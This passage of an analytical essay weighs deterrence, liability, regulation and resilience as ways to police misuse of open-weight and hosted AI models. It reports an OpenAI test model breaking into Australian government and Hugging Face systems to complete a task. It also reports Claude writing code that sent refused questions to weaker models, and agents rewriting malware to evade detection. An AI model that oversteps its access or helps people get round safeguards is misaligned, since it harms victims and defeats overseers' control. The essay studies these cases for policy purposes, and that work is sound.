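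EncroChat sold modified Android phones for about €1,000 each, plus roughly €1,500 for six months of service. The phones sent encrypted messages, and a user could erase everything on them by entering a special code. French police kept finding them on suspects and traced the company's servers to a data centre in Roubaix. In April 2020, with a French court's permission and help from Dutch police, they used the network to plant software on the phones. The software copied messages from the phones' memory, where they were readable, and kept sending new ones to the police. In June the company noticed and told its customers to get rid of their phones.

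By then the police had more than 115 million conversations from over 60,000 users. In June 2023 Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted 6,558 arrests worldwide and 7,134 years of prison sentences. That is about one arrest for every nine users, although not everyone arrested had owned one of the phones. The police had also seized or frozen nearly €900 million and seized more than 100 tonnes of cocaine and 923 weapons.

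The operation also collected messages from everyone on the network, not just named suspects, and defendants in several countries argued that this was unlawful. England normally bars evidence from intercepted calls in criminal trials, but its Court of Appeal allowed the messages in 2021 because the software had copied them from storage rather than in transit. European authorities defended the scale of the operation partly by saying that a very high proportion of EncroChat's customers were criminals, a claim nobody could make about the people who download Qwen or GLM.

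Police could use similar methods against a criminal website that runs an open-weight model for paying customers, like the fake hacker AI. The site has servers, and its operators may keep users' requests and payment details. Officers could also run such a site themselves, much as the FBI secretly ran an encrypted phone company called ANOM. That operation led to more than 800 arrests by June 2021. If police break into a gang's phones, they may also learn that its members use a local model and what they use it for.

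None of this would reach someone who downloads a model and uses it alone. EncroChat's phones had to contact the company's servers, but a downloaded model can run with the internet switched off, and its weights are only numbers, which can't send messages. Police could hide a reporting function in a program that runs models, but most of the people it caught would be innocent. Users can also choose from many such programs, some with code that anyone can inspect. Infiltration can therefore replace some of the evidence a provider would have held about an organised group, but not the provider's view of all its users, which is how a lone person planning an attack might come to anyone's attention.

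### Can a licence do what a tariff did?

Developers usually publish open-weight models with a licence that forbids harmful uses. Telephone companies' tariffs had similar terms, which the companies could enforce by disconnecting the line. A developer that discovers a breach of its licence cannot cut off the user, so it would have to sue.

A developer that sued a user for breaking a model's licence might lose. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright probably does not protect model weights, because an automatic process produces them and they serve a purely functional purpose. A licence normally permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, so without copyright in the weights there may be nothing to license. The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but some American courts will not let a contract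 forbid the copying of material that copyright law leaves free. Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and a criminal can get the file from somebody else.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, although there were obvious cases to bring. People had widely used open image models to make fake nude pictures of real women, which the licences appeared to prohibit. Some of these developers are among the world's largest companies and could easily afford to sue.

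The San Francisco City Attorney used California's consumer protection law to sue the owners of websites that produced such pictures. By June 2025, one company had agreed to pay $100,000, and ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California. The case did not depend on any licence. It had some success because the websites had owners, customers and income, much like the racing-results businesses that lost their telephone lines.

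Henderson and Lemley do not think the law should make these licences enforceable, because the same terms can deter researchers from testing a model and keep competitors from building on it. They would instead have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit. That seems right for criminals, who are unlikely to obey a licence if they already ignore the law against fraud. Licences may still influence a respectable company that wants to stay on good terms with the developer.

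### Cloud companies and hosting sites

Large models need expensive hardware, and many people rent it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that companies renting out computing power act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. These companies would protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer used, verify customers' identities and claims, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments.

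Cloud companies have much of the necessary information because they need it for billing. Heim and colleagues think these companies could probably tell from basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the job has used. The companies cannot currently verify details such as what data a customer is training on without access to the customer's code and data. In this respect, they are like a telephone company that has call records but no wiretap.

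That would be enough to notice someone training a model at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, which is the proposal's purpose, but not to pick out a swindler. A rented machine writing fake invoices looks much like one writing real ones, and the cloud company would have to read its customers' data to tell them apart. Know-your-customer checks would at least give the police a name once they had traced an attack to a rented machine.

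Cloud companies' rental records can help police trace misuse of the strongest open models, because few people own the hardware to run them. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to Cornelißen, far more than an ordinary laptop has. A criminal who wants to use it must buy, rent or steal expensive equipment. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best models of any given time within a year or less, so criminals can fairly soon get the same capability without a cloud company. Some criminals also hijack models that other people run, in which case any rental records would lead to the victim. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over poorly protected models and use them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

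Heim and colleagues used President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as their example of how cloud oversight might begin, but Ansari lists that order as revoked. Heim and colleagues also warned that strict rules in one country could drive customers to cloud companies in another.

Websites that distribute models can refuse to host those made for abuse. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for image models, banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from its card payment processors. The news site 404 Media reported in July that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. Such a ban makes a model harder for casual users to find and may reduce impulsive misuse, but it does not remove copies from people's computers.

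### Controls at the point of harm

Most crimes committed with a local model eventually require a step outside the computer. A swindler needs a bank to move the money, and a person trying to make a biological weapon needs materials. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that governments should concentrate on these later steps, because capable open-weight models are already so widely available that a ban would not keep them from criminals.

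Banks are well placed to stop fraud, since they see the payment whichever model wrote the message. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. Because banks now lose money when they miss a fraud, they have the same motive to catch it that AT&T had to catch blue boxes. A bank that sees a pensioner sending her savings to a week-old account can delay the payment and call her without knowing whether AI was involved.

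Suppliers of custom DNA can do the same for some biological threats. Many compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and check who is buying. But in October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer, and that the suppliers' screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. A laboratory with its own machine for making DNA could also bypass the supplier, just as someone running a downloaded model bypasses the provider.

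The equivalent control for hacking is to repair the software that criminals attack. Rescorla wants governments to help find and fund the most important repairs, in hospitals, power and water systems, and widely used free software whose maintainers have little money. Rescorla expects attackers to stay ahead for some time, because they have the same tools and can often attack before a repair arrives.

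These controls work equally well against misuse of hosted and open-weight models, but each covers only one kind of harm. A stalker can threaten someone without making a payment that a bank could stop. If a model helps someone plan a shooting, the next company involved may be a gun shop that notices nothing unusual.

### The case for publishing the weights

Open-weight models give lawful users much of what Carterfone gave telephone customers. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to an AI company. A business can adapt one and rely on it, because nobody can cut off its access as Anthropic cut off Windsurf's. AISI warns that a developer who releases a model openly permanently loses the ability to monitor its users or recall it, but also says that some of AISI's own safety research requires access to the weights.

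Competition makes the models cheaper as well. On tasks that both could solve every time, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A school or small charity might not be able to afford the higher price. Rescorla adds that people will use open models anyway, so some should come from developers they have reason to trust, since a developer could secretly train a model to write insecure code for particular customers. Published weights let outsiders look for such tricks, although nobody can yet reliably rule them out.

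Defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse them. After the OpenAI test model broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack with a leading American model. The records were full of real attack code, and the model's safeguards blocked the work. TechNode (2026) reports that Hugging Face finished the investigation by running GLM-5.2 on its own computers. A hosted provider could solve this by giving verified security teams a less restricted version, but a team under attack may not have time to apply and might not want to send the evidence to another company.

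Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the same systems could help stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replied in The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. These points can both be true, because Hugging Face has expert staff who could put a powerful model to work within days, while most organisations that criminals attack lack such staff.

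The record since GLM-5.3's release gives some support to those who think the danger has been exaggerated. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's claim, made a few weeks earlier, that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had been openly available in April. After a wave of serious software flaws and reported break-ins that some called Black October, Lambert largely stood by the claim, noting that an attacker needs much more than one flaw to do serious damage, but admitted to being "nervous about it". So far there is little public evidence that open-weight models have caused a disaster. But Lambert's article appeared only two months after the release, and companies often take longer than that to discover a break-in.

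## When punishment afterwards is enough, and when it comes too late

Punishing one offender may discourage others, and damages may compensate the victim. How well either works depends on how likely the police are to catch the offender, how much the offender has to lose, and how much harm one offence can do before anyone reacts. All three differ greatly between a stolen telephone call and an attack on a hospital's computers.

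### What an offender stands to lose

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats crime as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. In the simplest version, for someone who cares only about the average result, the threat of punishment works when

p × F > G

where p is the chance of punishment, F is what the punishment would cost the offender in money terms (including the value they put on staying out of prison), and G is the gain from the offence.

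A government can therefore discourage a crime by hiring more detectives or by imposing heavier penalties. Heavier fines cost less than more detectives, but a court can't collect more than the offender owns. Becker also mentions that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size.

Catching every offender would be far too expensive. According to figures Becker cites, American authorities in 1965 spent about $500 on police and courts for each reported serious crime, and $2,000 for each arrest. Becker looks for the policy that minimises the combined harm from crime and cost of fighting it, which normally means leaving some offenders unpunished. That is sensible when each crime does modest damage, but much harder to accept if one unpunished offender could kill thousands of people.

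### A caller who cheats every day

Toll fraud fits this model well. Suppose a caller with a blue box saves $5 on each free call. If one call in 1,000 leads to a punishment that costs the caller $10,000, the expected cost of each free call is $10, so paying for the call is cheaper. If the telephone company caught only one call in 4,000, the expected cost would fall to $2.50, and the caller would save money on average by cheating.

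Some callers will never make this calculation, but the company has many chances to catch them. If it catches one call in 1,000, the chance of catching this caller is about 18% within a year and 63% within five. On average, the caller will have made about 1,000 free calls by the time they are caught, worth $5,000, which many offenders could pay back. AT&T could tolerate imperfect policing because each failure cost it so little.

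A lot of AI misuse is similar to telephone misuse. Someone who sells fake product reviews has to produce them week after week, and one more day of fake reviews does little damage. The main difference is the chance of punishment, which may be close to zero for a scammer in another country. If it were one in 100,000 for each offence, it would take a punishment worth $500,000 to deter even an offence that gains $5.

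### One attack that costs $500 million

Now suppose a hacker with $50,000 in savings uses a model to help shut down a hospital chain's computers. The hacker expects a ransom of $2 million, and the attack does $500 million of damage. The chance of conviction is 5%, and the hacker would give up $3 million to avoid the prison sentence.

The expected punishment is 5% of $3.05 million, or $152,500, which is far less than the ransom. For it to match the ransom, the police would have to catch about two in three such hackers, or the punishment would have to be as bad for the hacker as losing $40 million. No court can take that much from someone with $50,000. Even after a conviction, the hospitals could recover only one ten-thousandth of their loss.

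*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that cannot pay fully for the harm they cause. The threat of a lawsuit deters them too little, because they can lose no more than they own, whether they do $1 million of damage or $500 million. The threat of prison can add some deterrence, but not for a terrorist who expects to die or a spy whose government will protect them.

The law can also put pressure on the model's provider. Suppose the provider could spend $10 million a year on safeguards that cut the annual chance of such an attack from 4% to 1%. Average damage would fall by $15 million a year, from $20 million to $5 million, so the safeguards would be worth buying. Whether the provider buys them depends on how much of that $15 million it would save itself. The first four rows below ignore the provider's reputation, and rows two to four assume that it is liable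 however careful it has been.

| Legal position | Provider's yearly saving from the safeguards | Does it spend the $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability for users' crimes | $0 | No |
| Full liability, and it can pay | $15 million | Yes |
| Full liability, but it has only $100 million | $3 million | No |
| Full liability, but victims can prove only half the damage | $7.5 million | No |
| A rule requires the safeguards | Does not matter | Yes, if someone enforces the rule |

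In the third row, the provider would need about $333 million in assets before the safeguards paid for themselves. Under a negligence rule it would need only $250 million, because a careful provider would owe nothing. The rule in the last row works whatever the provider owns, but the regulator has to choose the right safeguards. If the safeguards cut the risk only from 4% to 3%, the rule would make the provider spend $10 million to prevent $5 million of damage.

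### Choosing between lawsuits and rules

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches on four factors. Three of them appear in that table: whether the wrongdoer can pay, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk. The fourth is administrative cost, which differs because inspectors are paid every year but courts act only after someone is hurt.

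Liability is usually a better choice than regulation when companies know things that regulators don't. An AI company knows its own models better than an official does, and having to pay for harm gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept that regulators have limited expertise and information, but still favour regulation because they think developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They would start with broad principles, such as a duty to keep models safe and secure. Regulators would watch closely how developers met those principles and write more specific rules as they learned what worked.

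Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that governments should directly restrict activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. By these tests, toll fraud belongs with ordinary accidents, because AT&T knew when it had lost money, could often find the line responsible, and was owed sums that a customer could pay. The hospital attack is much closer to the activities that governments should restrict directly, and an engineered disease is closer still.

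Governments can use both regulation and liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that regulators don't know enough about the risk and that lawsuits miss some of the harm, and finds that using both is generally better than relying on either. A rule can set a minimum that even a nearly bankrupt company must meet, and liability can give a richer company a reason to do more.

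### Could an AI company pay for a disaster?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers whether AI companies could pay a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay it. Most of the smaller AI companies would probably go bankrupt, leaving the victims only partly compensated. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money, if their investors did not panic. Those judgements rest on the companies' finances in mid-2025 and are already out of date, but the test remains useful because a company can grow quickly and still be unable to pay if the damage it might enable grows too.

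Insurance does not currently fill the gap. Ordinary business policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that the major developers jointly own. An insurer that expected to pay for a disaster would have a strong reason to inspect its customers' safeguards. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the idea, but he opposes making insurance compulsory for the small, frequent losses that existing policies mostly cover.

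The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the American nuclear industry must pay for an accident at the insurance available to it, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*. A plant operator is also liable for harm that other people cause if its own security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should likewise answer for misuse of their models. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but it does not reduce damage that exceeds it.

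Some disasters would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit or pay damages. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers companies racing to build AI that might destroy them all. Each company would suffer equally whether it or a rival launched the fatal system, so fear of the disaster gives it little reason to let the rival go first. The paper proposes that a developer deposit a large sum before launch and lose it for a breach that occurs before any disaster, such as launching without independent safety certification. Similarly, a provider could forfeit money for skipping a required misuse test, before any criminal had used the model.

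### Three hours from one stolen token

When deterrence fails, somebody has to stop the offender before the damage is complete. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report shows how little time there can be. Hackers whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion gang stole one developer token, a digital pass that lets a programmer's software log in. About three hours later they had full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems. In another case, a suspected member of the gang broke into a software supplier and copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 of its corporate customers. That took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

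Suppose a provider checked every account once a day and always recognised an intruder. It would have only a one in eight chance of catching a three-hour attack in progress if the attack began at a random time. With checks every three hours, the provider would always catch the attack in progress, but on average it would be half over. Even daily checks would catch a three-week romance scam on its first day.

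Human investigators can therefore stop a long campaign, but often not a single quick intrusion. Classifiers that block a request within seconds are fast enough, and so are automatic alarms on the victim's network. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the gang and helped victims repair the damage, but nobody could make the stolen data secret again. The hackers took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology company and put it on a public website to force the company to pay.

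These are some of the most notable cases Anthropic found, so three hours is not typical. Skilled hackers could also work quickly before AI. Anthropic is more worried that one person can now run attacks that used to need a team.

The Russian espionage case in the same report shows a different weakness in punishment. Anthropic's evidence about the group is consistent with public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking operation associated with Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, spent several days taking apart a stolen drone vision system, and tampered with hotel guest WiFi to reach Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers staying there.

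Defenders normally slow such groups down by learning to recognise their malware, which forces them to write new malware. This group had AI agents check whether security products had detected its malware and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. The threat of prison probably meant little to people working for the Russian state, since their chance of being convicted, which Becker calls p, was close to zero. Anthropic could close their accounts, but it couldn't take back the drone designs or the private messages they had already stolen.

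### Dangerous research that may not be a crime

Anthropic's biological cases are harder still, because there may be no offence to punish. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The research might help develop vaccines, but it was to take place at a military institute, and the same knowledge could make the virus a more effective weapon.

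The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with other companies to shut down the relays that hid where the requests came from. The operator regained access within days. The platform's developers then changed it so that questions Claude would refuse went to models with weaker safeguards. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developers presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

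In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher had to use two of its weakest models, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. Someone else used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application about the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

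Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists meant harm, and many of them may have been doing useful work. But if such research led to the release of a dangerous virus, the police would be investigating after people had begun to die, and they could not make everyone who had learned the method forget it.

Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone cannot tell beneficial biology from harmful, because the same experiment can serve either purpose. It would give its most advanced biological help only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Checking users beforehand would probably catch careless applicants more easily than it would catch a state laboratory with a respectable name. It would also burden honest scientists at small or unfamiliar institutions, who would have to show they are legitimate before asking a question.

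### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can gain time by letting defenders use a model first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, through Project Glasswing, because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

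Defenders used the head start to find more flaws than they could fix. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By then anyone could download the comparable GLM-5.3. A staged release can help only to the extent that people fix flaws before it ends.

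In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. According to its launch announcement, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. They also restrict many biological questions whose answers could be used for either medicine or weapons. Unlike a ban, these safeguards act before the user gets an answer. They also apply to users Anthropic has never noticed, which helps when a banned operator can return within days.

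Some evidence suggests that the restrictions have made misuse harder. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models in the eight months its September report covers, and every hacking case involved less capable Claude models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, partly to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes but never reached the model.

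This is encouraging but limited evidence. Fable had been public for only about three months, fewer people had access to Mythos, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it notices. The less capable models were also good enough for the espionage group and the extortion gang. So restricting the best model can at most prevent the worst attacks, while ordinary crime continues with the other models.

### Bills that would let the government act first

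In the United States, Anthropic decides for itself whether to hold a model back. Three major proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. As of 4 December 2026 none was law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* by Transformer, a news site about AI policy.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would restrict release the most, by requiring approval for every advanced model before it is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. It therefore combines rules and liability, as Shavell recommends based on his model.

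Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, more than three times as long as the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. A rule written for today's most dangerous ability could easily take effect after anyone can download a model that has it.

Approval before release matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, but an American regulator could not stop a Chinese company from publishing one in China. Requiring approval could also delay good models. If officials held one back for six months, hospitals and schools would go without its benefits for that time, and the loss would be easy to overlook because newspapers would not report on individual victims.

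### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this kind of control puts the main defence in the wrong place. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that a request for a persuasive email doesn't show the model whether the email will go to customers or to victims. An email filter, a web browser or a bank has more context. Narayanan and Kapoor would improve those defences and make society better able to absorb an attack and recover from it. They also warn that confining AI to a few companies creates a single point of failure. If criminals got hold of a restricted model anyway, everyone else would be less prepared.

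Spam supports their argument. Nobody needed permission to send email, but it stayed useful because companies built filters. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) cites an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam without these filters.

Testing before release also has limits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that some harms appear only when people use a system in the real world, so even a careful test cannot anticipate them. It calls for governments to pay more attention to what happens after harm, including how hard it is for victims to prove what an AI system did. This is a good reason to improve the response to harm, but tests that would find a danger in time are still worth running.

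If the hospitals in the example could restore their computers from backups within a day, the damage might be $5 million instead of $500 million. The provider's $10 million safeguards would then prevent only $150,000 of damage a year on average, and the hospitals would do better to pay for good backups. But the backups have to survive the attack. A political hacker in Anthropic's report tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would let the hacker back in.

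Other defences take too long to deploy. A bank can delay a suspicious payment in seconds, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. The case for resilience is therefore much stronger for fraud and most hacking than for a disease that spreads between people. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments should strengthen these defences whatever they decide about models.

### When should a government restrict what a model can do?

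Anderljung and Hazell agree that society is usually better off acting later, when people know more about what an offender is doing. They would restrict an AI ability when later defences are inadequate, when the possible harm is very large, or when the restriction would have little effect on lawful users. The case for restriction is strongest when all three apply.

They compare the harm that a restriction prevents with the good it destroys. For a filter that blocks requests completely, their formula reduces to

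(m ÷ u) × (h ÷ v) × (t ÷ f)

where m and u are the numbers of harmful and lawful requests, h is the average harm from a harmful one and v is the average value of a lawful one. The filter blocks a share t of the harmful requests and, by mistake, a share f of the lawful ones. If the result is above 1, the filter does more good than harm.

The first example is a fraud filter, with invented numbers. One request in 100,000 is fraudulent and costs a victim $500, and each lawful request is worth $1. The filter stops 40% of the fraud and 2% of lawful requests. For every 100,000 requests, it saves victims an average of $200 but blocks about $2,000 worth of lawful use, so the ratio of value saved to value lost is 0.1.

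Suppose that only one request in 100 million seeks help with a biological weapon, but that such requests cause an average of $100 million of harm each, counting the many attempts that fail. A filter that stops 95% of them and blocks 0.05% of lawful requests scores 1,900. The filter would still be worth having if the harm estimate were a thousand times too high. Even blocking all of a small field's most dangerous questions might be justified, provided real researchers had another way to ask them.

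Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2021 case in which two researchers changed a drug-discovery program so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It listed more than 40,000 in a few hours on a 2015 laptop, and predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Somebody still has to make the substance, so Anderljung and Hazell think controls on materials and chemical suppliers probably matter even more than controls on the software. For fraudulent emails, they favour keeping records and investigating suspicious accounts over trying to stop a model from writing persuasively.

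### Harm that nobody asked for

Becker's offender weighs a gain against a punishment. In June 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Australian government websites without any such person directing them. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a test model in training had to find how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in Victoria. When it could not find the figures, it broke into a Medicare statistics service and took internal files and login credentials. OpenAI's models also accessed the sites of three other agencies. The company said the models took no records about individual patients or crimes.

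Nobody at OpenAI had asked for a break-in, so there was no misuser to deter. A human burglar might have worried about getting caught during the three months that followed, but threatening the model with prison would be pointless. The company discovered the activity only in mid-August, while reviewing old training runs after its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. It told the first two agencies on 10 September and the last on 24 September.

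The law can still put pressure on the developer, which chose the task, the safeguards and the level of monitoring. Shavell's four factors therefore apply to OpenAI much as they would to a factory whose machinery injures a passer-by, though the history of the telephone has no similar case.
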